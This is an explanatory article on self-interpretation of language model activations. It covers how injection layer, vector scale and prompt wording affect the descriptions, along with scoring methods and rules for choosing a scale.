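# How injection layer, vector scale and prompt wording change a language model's descriptions of its own activations

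## How a model is made to describe an activation, and which settings must be chosen

Self-interpretation is a technique for finding out what the numbers inside a large language model represent. A researcher copies a vector out of the model while it processes some text, inserts the vector into a second prompt in place of a word, and has the model explain that "word" in ordinary prose. Older tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one property in a model's internal state, need labelled examples and can only find properties that somebody thought to label. Self-interpretation needs no labels, at least in its untrained form, where the researcher neither changes the model's weights nor fits anything else to data. The researcher must still choose several settings, which affect the explanation the model gives.

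### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks: attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so the old value stays in the sum. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out the other positions that attention reads,

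m = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m + MLP(m)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a particular layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final value into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A vector has a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is |v| = √(v₁² + v₂² + …), so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Dividing it by its norm gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1, and multiplying that by a scale of 10 gives (6, 8). Interpretability researchers mostly assume that the direction represents the meaning and the length represents its strength, so they are willing to change the length before inserting a vector.

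Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have entries in a vector, so a single entry rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the standard equations, in which σ is a simple nonlinear function:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

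Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction. The features come without labels, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a language model guess what those texts share. Self-interpretation instead uses only the decoder direction.

### One run, step by step

One example is the template that Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) used on Llama-3.1-8B in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. If the source prompt is "Tell me about factorials," the researcher runs the model on it and copies the residual stream after layer 19 at the last token. Pepper and colleagues also subtract the average activation over roughly 50,000 such prompts, so that the resulting vector, h, is specific to factorials.

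A map f then prepares h for insertion. Here, f divides h by its norm and multiplies the result by a chosen scale s, so f(h) = s · h/|h|.

The interpretation prompt is the user message `What is the meaning of "□"?`, where □ is the placeholder. The researcher also writes the start of the model's reply, `The meaning of "□" is "`, which is called a prefill. Because the prefill stops partway through a definition, almost any continuation will take the form of a definition. As the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's vector with f(h) and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Later tokens attend to the inserted vector as they would to any other, and the model generates text until it closes the quotation.

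### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, put the procedure into a general form. Four things identify the vector: a source prompt S, a position i in it, a model M and a layer ℓ. Five more define what happens to it: a target prompt T, a position i\* in that prompt, a map f, a model M\* and a layer ℓ\*. The researcher runs M on S, applies f to the activation at position i and layer ℓ, runs M\* on T up to layer ℓ\*, and there overwrites the activation at position i\*:

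h\*(i\*, ℓ\*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

In the factorial example, M and M\* are the same model, ℓ is 19 and ℓ\* is 0. But M\* may also be a larger model, and f may be anything from the identity to a learned matrix. Several older techniques are special cases of this setup. One is the logit lens, a 2020 method that reads a next-token guess off a middle layer. It corresponds to inserting the activation at the last layer with f as the identity, in which case the wording of T has no effect.

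The general form lets researchers choose T freely. In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of three names with short descriptions, followed by a bare "x", and replaced the "x" with activations from the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". With vectors from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With vectors from layer 5, it described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with vectors from layer 6, it described Diana herself, with her dates.

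The paper warns that layers after the insertion can add knowledge, so a description shows what the model can infer from the vector, which may be more than the vector stores. For example, a vector that only identifies Diana would be enough to produce the dates "1961-1997". The procedure does rule out help from the source text, since the second run never sees it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared their method with trained probes on twelve tasks of extracting a fact from a name, using the model GPT-J. Their method was significantly more accurate on six. In identifying a company's chief executive, it was 47.8% accurate, compared with 5.0% for the probe. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they counted an example as correct if any injection layer produced the right answer.

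*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), developed concurrently with *Patchscopes*, uses much the same idea but is a single recipe rather than a family of them. The describing model is always the model under study, and no map is applied to the activation, so it keeps its original length. The prompt presents the vector as a message to summarise and prefills the answer with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". *SelfIE* repeats the placeholder five times and overwrites all five copies at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. In a test on text-based games, the model had to say which of two states an object was in, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The method scored between 60% and 80% depending on the source layer, about level with a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

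### Replacement and norm-matched addition

Both papers overwrite the placeholder. In terms of a vector v and a scale s, replacement is

h′ = s · v/|v|

where h′ is the placeholder's new residual stream. *SelfIE* is the case s = |v|. Nothing of the old value h survives at that position and layer, and the new norm is exactly s, whatever is normal for the model at that depth. A value of s therefore means little without the model and the layer beside it.

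The alternative keeps the old value and adds to it:

h′ = h + a · |h| · v/|v|

Here a is the ratio of the added vector's length to the length of h, the residual stream activation it is added to. At a = 1 the two are equally long, in any model and at any layer. If v and h are at right angles, as two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions roughly are, h′ is about 1.41 times as long as h and has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so half of what the later layers receive still comes from the placeholder. At a = 5 the cosine with v rises to 0.98, and adding the vector is nearly the same as replacing h with it.

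In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fixed a at 1 for their trained verbalizers, which are models fine-tuned to answer questions about inserted activations. They first tried replacement but abandoned it because norms at the placeholder positions grew enormously during training. However, the same paper uses replacement with a constant scale for Claude Haiku 3.5, so neither method has become the standard. Meng and colleagues, who also train their model, leave the value of a adjustable and insert the vector at several neighbouring tokens, using the average norm over those tokens in place of |h|.

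### The settings

Before a run, a user has to choose the scale (s or a), the injection layer, the source layer, the wording of the interpretation prompt, the placeholder token and the number of placeholders. Published choices differ on nearly all of these settings. The table includes *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to SAE decoder directions and found that the results were very sensitive to the scale.

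| Work | Insertion and scale | Injection layer | Wording | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | replacement, original length | 3 | summary of a message | one token, repeated five times |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, entity descriptions | replacement, original length | same as source layer | three described names, then the placeholder | "x", once |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | replacement, scales from 0 to 200 | 2 | meaning of a word | "X", in question and prefill |
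| Karvonen and colleagues, open models | norm-matched addition, a = 1 | after the second layer | source layer number, then any question | "?", one per activation |
| Pepper and colleagues | replacement, scales from 0.1 to 23.3 | 0 (the embeddings) | meaning of the placeholder | a reserved token, in question and prefill |
| Meng and colleagues | norm-matched addition, adjustable a | the layer the SAE was trained on | fixed task instruction | a span of tokens |

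Papers number layers differently, which matters when copying their settings. Pepper and colleagues use layer 0 to mean the embedding, before any layer has run. Karvonen and colleagues also count from zero, but their "after layer 0" means after the first full layer.

The experimenter can choose any source layer for an ordinary activation, but the source layer for an SAE feature is fixed as the layer the SAE was trained on.

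Prompt wording varies the most. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried a prompt that has the model repeat "X" four times exactly as written, which works better for features that represent a particular string of letters than for those that represent a meaning. A template reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) casts the model as a meticulous AI researcher, puts one rare character between a pair of "concept" tags, and requests two or three text snippets that describe the vector.

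The choice of placeholder matters only if the model processes it before the vector goes in. Pepper and colleagues point out that the original token has no effect when the vector goes in at the embedding. If the vector goes in at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder, such as an "x" or a "?", and traces of it can affect the answer.

### Scoring a description

Comparing settings requires a way to score the resulting descriptions. For SAE features, two methods are common, and both check a description against the feature's behaviour.

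In generation scoring, a model writes new texts to fit the description, and the researcher runs them through the SAE. The hit rate is the share of texts that activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to ocean tides. A model given the description "the rise and fall of tides" writes ten short texts, and eight activate the feature, so the hit rate is 80%. Given "things to do with the sea", it writes ten texts about fishing, ships and beaches. Only the three that mention a tide activate the feature, so the hit rate is 30%.

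Detection scoring uses existing texts. A judge, usually a separately prompted language model, reads the description and picks out the texts it expects to activate the feature. Suppose five of ten texts activate it. Given the description "the rise and fall of tides", the judge picks four texts, all correct. Given "things to do with the sea", it picks eight, including all five correct ones. Results are usually summarized with the F1 score, which combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of activating texts found. The first description scores 0.89 and the second 0.77.

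The vague description therefore scores much worse on one measure but only slightly worse on the other. Pepper and colleagues see the same kind of disagreement in real data, which is a reason to report both measures. Their hit rate is also lenient in that it counts any nonzero activation anywhere in the text, however weak, except on the start-of-text token. Meng and colleagues instead have a judge compare each new description with an existing label. They acknowledge that agreement with a label does not establish that the description is correct, since the label is itself a guess from example texts.

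### Fluent answers to the wrong question

A badly chosen scale or layer usually produces a well-formed sentence rather than an error message, because the model can write definitions without the inserted vector, and the prefill leads it to write one whether or not the vector has conveyed anything.

Pepper and colleagues give an example that they say they chose because it is striking. The feature comes from an SAE released by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The untrained method described it as a small hill or mound of earth at scale 1 (0% hit rate), a device that detects and reports events at scale 2 (17%), and a formal meeting at scale 3 (3%). The feature actually responds to code that defines event handlers. The same model described it that way when given an adapter (a small learned map applied to the vector), and those descriptions had hit rates of 98% to 100%. A reader who saw only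 the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Training does not remove this problem. Karvonen and colleagues report that their models frequently answer even when confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

A useful description must therefore depend on the inserted vector and be true of it. A description that meets both conditions is grounded. Some descriptions meet only one. "A word or phrase used to refer to something specific" fits nearly any vector, but a model could write it with no vector at all. The description of a small hill may well have come from the vector, but it is still wrong.

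Chen and colleagues have a measure for the first condition, which they call the relevancy score. For each token of the description they take the probability the model gives it with the vector inserted and subtract the probability without:

score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens, h) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

In the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the words "Mount Everest" may score high while the rest score near zero, because any model that has just written "Mount Everest" could continue that way. A high score doesn't establish that the description is true.

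A trained verbalizer's descriptions may also not depend on the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion, in which a model trained to predict the tokens near an activation can answer by rewriting the text being processed, without using the activation. One test is to look in the explanations for information that the text does not contain. The same paper applied verbalizers to twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and found the word in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions. Because the experimenters chose the secret words, these models also provide a known answer to check the explanations against. An ordinary activation has no such reference, whereas an SAE feature has its activating texts.

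## What happens to the description as the inserted vector grows

The description changes a great deal as the inserted vector's scale grows. A larger scale makes the vector longer without changing its direction, so direction alone does not determine the description. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw these changes in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, at scales up to 200.

At low scales the model gave many contradictory descriptions of the same feature. At high scales it produced filler such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The accurate descriptions came from scales in between, often around 30 to 50, but the range varied by feature. Understanding a single feature therefore required reading the output at every scale.

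Filler is less dangerous than a wrong description at low scale, because a reader can recognise filler without knowing anything about the feature. Low-scale descriptions are usually specific, so their errors are harder to notice.

### Latent 41101

The hill, the event detector and the formal meeting in Pepper and colleagues' example all describe the same SAE feature (or "latent"), number 41101 from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B. None of the three descriptions had a hit rate above 17%. The model picked the most probable token at every step, so the differences come from the scale and not from random sampling. The event detector scored best, probably because it overlaps with the feature's real subject, code that handles events. The feature's existing label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", had a hit rate of 2% and was shared by fifty-one features in the same SAE.

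This case is extreme. Untrained descriptions of held-out features from this SAE averaged a 48.1% hit rate when Pepper and colleagues kept the best of six scales for each feature. The scale labels also mean different things with and without an adapter. An untrained vector at scale 1 has length 1, but an adapter multiplies the vector again by a learned factor, which started at 30 for the 70B model. The untrained method might have done better at scale 20 or 30. If so, all three descriptions come from the low range, which would fit their contradicting one another.

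### Watkins's experiments on GPT-J

Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, found a similar pattern before anyone applied the method to SAE features. Watkins replaced a token's embedding in GPT-J with an arbitrary 4,096-dimensional vector and had the model complete `A typical definition of '□' is "`, which amounts to replacement at layer 0. Watkins measured distances from the centroid, the average of all 50,257 token embeddings, rather than from zero. The centroid has length 1.72, and most token embeddings are about 1 away from it.

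In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins drew a line from the centroid through each of ten token embeddings and collected definitions at points along it, out to a distance of 1,000. These are the results for "broccoli", shortened:

| Distance from centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | a person who is, or is not, a member of a group |
| 0.51 to 0.526 | a member of the British Royal Family |
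| 0.526 to 0.53 | a garden vegetable |
| 0.54 to 0.69 | a member of the cabbage family |
| 0.90 to 1.00 (near the token itself) | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9 to 94 | a vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 128.5 to 145.40 | a small, green, edible vegetable |
| 145.44 to 1,000 | a person in a group that has something in common |

The outer limit varied by token. "Transistor" lost its meaning at about 126 and "trumpet" at about 227. Some definitions became vaguer first. "London" went from the capital of England to a town somewhere in the Commonwealth, then to a person who lives in a particular place, and finally to a member of a group. Others, such as "broccoli", changed abruptly. Some of that abruptness may come from the decoding, because when a model always picks the most probable token, a gradual shift in the probabilities has no visible effect until a different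 word becomes the most probable.

The largest usable scale for "broccoli" is more than 270 times the smallest, but Pepper and colleagues describe the usable range for most inserted vectors as narrow. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-J's first layer normally receives token embeddings, so a direction from a middle layer is unfamiliar input there.

Changing the vector's direction damages the description more than increasing its length does. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins subtracted growing multiples of a direction for "begins with H" from the embedding of "hatred". Small multiples left the model's definition intact. Larger ones made it circular, and eventually the model described a person who is not a member of a particular group. *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024) reports that when embeddings are pushed in random directions, their meaning decays quickly as the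 angle changes. This supports the usual assumption that a vector's direction holds its meaning, though its length still affects whether the model can describe it.

Watkins also sampled 100 random points at each of 112 distances. These points had no known meaning, but at distances between about 2 and 200 the model often described specific things, such as small round holes or yellowish-white pieces of metal. So a specific description is not evidence that the scale is right or that the vector has any meaning.

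### What normalisation removes and the skip connection keeps

Part of the effect of scale follows from how a transformer layer works. The attention and MLP blocks do not read the residual stream directly. They read a normalised copy. In Llama and Gemma, the normalisation is RMSNorm:

norm(x) = g ⊙ √d · x/|x|

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, g is a fixed list of gains, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for vectors with near-zero length. GPT-J uses an older version, LayerNorm, which also removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), as Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. LayerNorm fixes the length too, so the same argument applies.

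Let u be the inserted direction, with length 1. Replacement puts s · u at the placeholder, and the next block reads

norm(s · u) = g ⊙ √d · u

The scale has cancelled. That block reads the same input at the placeholder whether s is 5 or 500. It then adds its output to the original vector and not to the normalised copy:

m = s · u + Attention(norm(s · u))

The skip connection carries the old value forward and preserves s. The MLP that follows reads norm(m), where the share of u depends on the length of s · u relative to the attention block's output. The same is true for every later block, and for later tokens when they attend to the placeholder. The scale therefore determines how far through the network the inserted direction persists as other blocks write to the same position.

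An idealised case illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose four blocks each add a vector of length 10, all at right angles to u and to one another. The residual stream then has length √(s² + 4 · 10²), and its cosine with u is s divided by that length.

| Scale s | Cosine with the inserted direction | Cosine with each of the four additions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
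| 50 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.05 |

*Self-explaining SAE features* suggests that low scales fail because the signal is too weak for the model to detect. But the first block after insertion receives even a very short vector at full size, so the signal must be weak relative to what the blocks add. At a scale of 5, most of the later layers' input is the early blocks' response to u. If u comes from a much deeper layer, that response may have little to do with u's meaning, which would explain why the low-scale descriptions are specific but wrong.

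In a real model, the blocks' additions vary in length and are not all at right angles. A block may add a component along u, which strengthens it, or against u, which weakens it. The block's output also depends on s, because s changes the mixture that every block after the first receives.

Watkins's distances allow a rough check of the argument. A typical token embedding has length 2, the centroid has length 1.72, and the distance between them is about 1. Since 1.72² + 1² is almost exactly 2², the line from the centroid to the token is roughly perpendicular to the centroid vector. A point on that line at distance r from the centroid therefore has a cosine of about r/√(1.72² + r²) with the direction from the centroid to the token. The cosine is 0.28 at a distance of 0.5, 0.50 at 1 and 0.99 at 10.

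Over the first few units, moving outward also turns the vector from a direction that all tokens share towards one specific to this token. This is enough to explain why the definitions start out generic and become specific. It also fits the finding in *Mapping the semantic void* that definitions of random points were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens lie. Beyond 10, the direction hardly changes. When the definition of "broccoli" changes to a person at a distance of 145, the first block reads almost exactly what it read at 50, so the change must come from the vector's length, which the skip connection preserves.

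Random points close to zero behave differently from points close to the centroid. Watkins found a wide variety of definitions at a distance of only 0.05 from zero. This is expected, because normalisation scales even a vector that short to full size without changing its direction.

### Scale under norm-matched addition

Norm-matched addition keeps the placeholder's old vector h, so the strength a does not cancel when the next block normalises the sum. If h and u are at right angles, the cosine between the sum and u is a/√(1 + a²), which rises from 0.71 at a = 1 to 0.89 at a = 2. Unlike changing the scale under replacement, changing the strength therefore changes the normalised input to that block.

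The strength also affects how far the additions turn the activation away from u. With illustrative values of |h| = 20 and the same four additions of length 10, the cosine with u falls from 0.71 to 0.58 at a = 1, and from 0.89 to 0.82 at a = 2.

Addition and replacement should also differ when the inserted vector is small. As *a* approaches zero under addition, the prompt becomes an ordinary one again, and the model describes the placeholder token. As *s* approaches zero under replacement, the placeholder's old content is still missing, and the early blocks' additions take its place.

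### Why very long vectors produce filler

None of this explains the filler at high scales. In the idealised case, the cosine with the inserted direction always rises as the vector grows, so the longest vector should give the clearest description.

A reader commenting on *Mapping the semantic void II* suggested an explanation but had not checked it. It relies on the last column of the table, the share left to each addition. In this explanation, an early attention head marks the placeholder as the word to define by adding a small vector at that position. A second head, at the end of the prompt, uses the marker to locate the placeholder and copy its meaning. The marker's size is limited because attention weights cannot exceed 1, however long the inserted vector is. If the inserted vector is very long, the marker is only a tiny part of the sum, and normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing.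 The second head then cannot locate the placeholder, and the model writes a definition without using its meaning.

Watkins replied that GPT-J still answers "A person who is a member of a group" when the quotation marks in the prompt contain nothing. This seemed to count against any explanation based on normalisation, because without an inserted vector no marker can have shrunk. But the result fits the comment quite well, since in both cases the model would be defining a word it cannot find. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) reports that language models share these odd definitions, and only speculates about the cause.

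The filler in Gemma 2B also resembles its prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues asked the model for the meaning of a word, and at high scales it more or less defined "word". A commenter on their post replaced "word" with "concept" and "number" for one feature and got slightly different descriptions at the higher scales. This also suggests that the filler depends on the prompt, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one feature.

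Other results in *Mapping the semantic void* are harder to explain this way. With the prompt `According to the dictionary, '□' means`, about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 from the centroid were "to be" or "to become". At a distance of 10,000, more than three quarters began with "a person who is a member of". If the model were defining a missing word at both distances, the answers should match. Perhaps they differ because a point near the centroid doesn't act as a missing word, since it has a length of about 1.7 and a direction that most tokens share. In that case, the filler has different causes at the two distances, and the comment explains only the filler at 10,000.

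A direct test would measure how strongly the end of the prompt attends to the placeholder as the scale rises. If that attention stays high after the filler appears, the marker explanation is wrong.

### Vectors that no text could produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at every token position to change a model's behaviour. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation from any text prompt is zero. This result does not establish that high scales fail because the inserted vector is unnatural, although it may appear to support that explanation.

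Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so they can produce only a countable set of activations, while the space around those activations is continuous. An activation changed by an injected vector therefore has zero probability of exactly matching one that a prompt can produce. The theorem covers both random steering vectors and the kind researchers normally use, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to create a match at one token position almost surely fails to match at the next.

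When a researcher inserts a vector at a single placeholder, at most a countable number of scales along any fixed direction could reproduce an activation from real text. A scale picked from a grid would almost certainly not be one of them, so the describing model nearly always works from an activation that could never have occurred in training.

The theorem applies equally to scales that give accurate descriptions and scales that give filler, so it cannot explain the difference between them. How close steered activations come to natural ones might matter more than whether they are exactly equal, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for future work.

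### Why a scale does not carry over to another setup

The effect of a scale depends on how long the inserted vector is relative to the rest of the residual stream, which tends to grow as layers add to it. In the idealised case, one block's addition has length 10 and all four together have length 20, so an inserted vector of length 50 is five times as long as the accumulated additions after one block but only two and a half times as long after four. Models also differ. Pepper and colleagues started the learned factor in their adapters at 5 for Llama-3.1-8B and at 30 for Llama-3.3-70B, although they inserted vectors of length 1 at the embeddings in both models.

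The useful scale can differ between experiments on the same model. In *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024), Watkins applied the GPT-J method to SAE features in Gemma 2B. The default scale was 3.8, about a tenth of the 30 to 50 that Kharlapenko and colleagues often found useful. This default comes from the average distance between Gemma's token embeddings and their centroid. Watkins also added the centroid to the scaled vector, and had seen no useful results without it.

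| Work | Model and place of insertion | Scale | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping the semantic void II* | GPT-J, embeddings | specific definitions from about 0.5 to between 126 and 227 | distance from the centroid |
| *Exploring SAE features* | Gemma 2B, embeddings | 3.8 by default | distance from the centroid |
| *Self-explaining SAE features* | Gemma 2B, layer 2 | often 30 to 50 | multiple of the decoder direction |
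| Pepper and colleagues | Llama 8B and 70B, embeddings | adapters start at 5 and 30 | multiple of a vector of length 1 |

The gap between the two Gemma values is also misleading, because Gemma's code multiplies every embedding by the square root of the vector's width before the first layer. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 entries, so the factor is about 45. If a vector goes into the embedding table at a scale of 3.8 before this multiplication, the scaled part enters the residual stream with a length of about 172. That is longer than a vector inserted directly at layer 2 with a scale of 50.

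The result can also depend on the software, because one library may apply the factor while the model runs and another may build it into the stored embedding table when it loads the model. A vector of length 3.8 written into that stored table would not be multiplied by the factor. A similar problem arises if one codebase sets decoder directions to length 1 before scaling and another keeps their trained lengths.

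Reporting the inserted vector's length as a multiple of the typical residual norm at that layer would remove much of this confusion. A reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* proposed a similar unit, the average length of the other activations in the prompt. The best scale would still vary between features, though. In *Exploring SAE features*, Watkins held the model and the insertion point fixed and found that some features needed a larger scale than others, for no clear reason.

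## Choosing a scale without knowing the right answer

The best scale varies by feature, so researchers have to find it for each one. This is straightforward if they can score the finished descriptions. Pepper and colleagues keep the scale whose description has the highest hit rate, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the untrained method's best result from five scales, as an upper bound. But scoring every scale is slow, and some vectors have nothing to score a description against. Kharlapenko and colleagues recall leaving out their scoring pipeline because it was too slow for many descriptions per feature. They looked instead for signals in the describing run itself. The problem remains even when the describing model is trained, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still sweeps the injection strength by hand.

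### Self-similarity and first-token entropy

The rule in *Self-explaining SAE features* combines two signals. Self-similarity is the cosine between the feature's decoder direction u and the residual stream after layer 16, at the last token of the interpretation prompt:

S(s) = cos(h₁₆(s), u)

Gemma 2B has 18 layers, so this measurement comes near the end of the model, at the position where it predicts the first word of its answer. If the model has picked up the inserted vector, some trace of it should be there.

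First-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about that first word. If p(t) is the probability of token t when the vector has scale s, then

H(s) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

An entropy of 0 means the model is certain, and an entropy of 2 bits means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Insert the direction at every scale on a grid and generate a description at each.
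2. Record S and H at each scale.
3. Divide each signal by its largest value on the grid, because self-similarities are often a few hundredths while entropies can be several bits.
4. Subtract the normalised entropy from the normalised self-similarity, with a weight α that sets their relative importance.
5. Keep the three scales with the highest result and read their descriptions.

Kharlapenko and colleagues don't write out the weighted difference. One natural form is

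C(s) = α · S(s)/max S − (1 − α) · H(s)/max H

Both signals are available before the model generates any text, so a researcher could run the prompt once per scale, compute C, and generate only the three descriptions worth reading.

The rule needs both signals because each is unreliable at a different end of the grid. Self-similarity keeps rising past the best scale, even after the descriptions have become generic. This would be expected from the skip connection, since a longer vector persists through more layers and leaves more for later tokens to copy. Self-similarity tracks how much of the direction reaches the end of the prompt, but the model may still be unable to turn it into a definition.

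The shape of the self-similarity curve may be more informative than its height. A commenter noticed that the curve tends to rise smoothly and flatten out, except for a middle stretch that bends the other way, and that the correct descriptions seemed to fall within that stretch. One of the authors replied that the pattern is common, but that random spikes and a slow rise at large scales sometimes obscure it. A person inspecting the curve, or a peak-finding algorithm, might therefore choose a scale better than a weighted difference does.

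Entropy is more useful at high scales, where it grows as the model loses the feature's meaning. It also often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, frequently at the scale that produces the best description. But the lowest entropy on the whole grid is usually at a smaller scale, sometimes zero.

An invented example with three scales shows how the combination can work:

| Scale | Self-similarity | Entropy (bits) | Self-similarity ÷ maximum | Entropy ÷ maximum | Difference |
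|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.04 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Entropy is lowest at scale 10 and self-similarity is highest at 120, but their equally weighted difference is largest at 40. The weight α doesn't need to be exact in this example, because the difference is largest at 40 for any α between about 0.17 and 0.67. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not tune α extensively.

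The choice of grid can matter more. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth scale, 200, with a self-similarity of 0.04 and an entropy of 11 bits. This scale scores zero, but it raises the largest entropy to 11, which shrinks the penalty on every other scale. The difference becomes 0.52 at scale 40 and 0.55 at scale 120, so the rule now selects 120. Anyone who reports a scale chosen this way should therefore also report the grid.

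### What the evaluation found

Kharlapenko and colleagues report that the best scale is in the composite's top three far more often than in the top three of either signal alone, though they give no figures. Their main test used half the features in an SAE trained on layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated descriptions at 32 scales from 0 to 200 and dropped features whose highest self-similarity was low. Llama 70B then judged whether the descriptions agreed with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 descriptions and about 54% with the top three.

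The full set of 32 scored three points lower than the top three, which is odd because the set includes those three. If the judge had counted a feature as a match whenever any description fitted the label, the full set could not have scored lower. The judge may have missed correct descriptions in a long list of wrong ones, or it may have assessed the set as a whole. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't explain how it scored a set, so the three-point gain doesn't reliably measure how much the composite rule helps. A better comparison would have been three scales picked at random, or a fixed scale of 40 for every feature. The useful range was often 30 to 50, so the fixed scale might have done nearly as well as the composite rule.

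The authors then drew 100 features at random from those where the judge, using all 32 descriptions, had found disagreement, and reviewed them by hand. They did this twice, because the two methods tend to describe different things. For example, feature 11866 responds most strongly to the word "compile" and weakly to some synonyms. The Neuronpedia label identified the word, while self-interpretation gave its broader meaning. In the more forgiving review, they accepted more descriptions of that kind as correct.

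| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Forgiving review | Stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-interpretation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the existing label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the correct description is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

All 100 features come from the roughly half where the judge saw a disagreement, and the authors had already removed features that looked likely to fail. Self-interpretation was correct on 68 of the 100 in the forgiving review, but because they are not a random sample, 68% is not an estimate of its accuracy across the SAE.

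The sample is more useful for comparing the two methods. Where a description and a label truly agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those features favour neither method. Among the disagreements, the forgiving review found only the self-interpretation correct in 33 cases and only the label correct in 9. In the stricter review, the counts were 20 and 21. Which method looks better therefore depends on how strictly descriptions are judged, such as whether "to assemble or put together" is acceptable for a feature for the word "compile". The labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing only a few of each feature's most activating texts.

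The review also shows how unreliable the judge was. In 35 of the 100 supposed disagreements (39 in the stricter review), both descriptions were correct. If the same proportion holds for all the disagreements and the judge never mistook a disagreement for agreement, the real rate of agreement was closer to 70% than to 51%. Nobody checked the features on which the judge had found agreement.

The human verdicts have problems too. The two reviews were supposed to differ in how flexibly they treated self-interpretation, so the number of labels judged correct should have stayed about the same, but it rose from 44 to 60. The reviewers must have changed their minds about some of the labels as well. One of the authors, replying to a commenter, called their own judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" stand-in for accuracy. They had looked at example texts from different levels of activation, and,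 as the commenter pointed out, an explanation that seems obvious from such examples can still fail to predict where the feature activates.

The most direct evidence about the composite rule is in the two rows where both methods were correct. The rule placed a correct description in the top three for 30 of 35 features in the forgiving review and 29 of 39 in the stricter one. So when a correct description existed at some scale, the rule left it out of the top three for about one feature in seven in the forgiving review and one in four in the stricter one. These figures cover few features, and only ones that Neuronpedia had also labelled correctly.

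### Detecting features the method cannot describe

For some features, no scale gives a good description. Kharlapenko and colleagues use the highest self-similarity on the grid to detect such features, and suggest that a value above roughly 0.01 generally indicates success. They give two examples where this test is wrong. Feature 2060 at layer 12 has low self-similarity, but the model's descriptions captured some of its meaning, a reference from "the first" to "the second". Feature 8912, which concerns "Sara" and "trace", has high self-similarity, but the model failed to describe it with either of two prompts. Average self-similarity also differs between layers, so each SAE and each measuring layer needs its own threshold.

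A threshold of 0.01 is very low for a cosine. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2B, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022. A random direction would therefore exceed 0.01 about a third of the time at a single scale, and the test takes the highest value over 32 scales. The comparison is rough because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, but a researcher should still measure the self-similarity of random vectors in the same setup before trusting the threshold.

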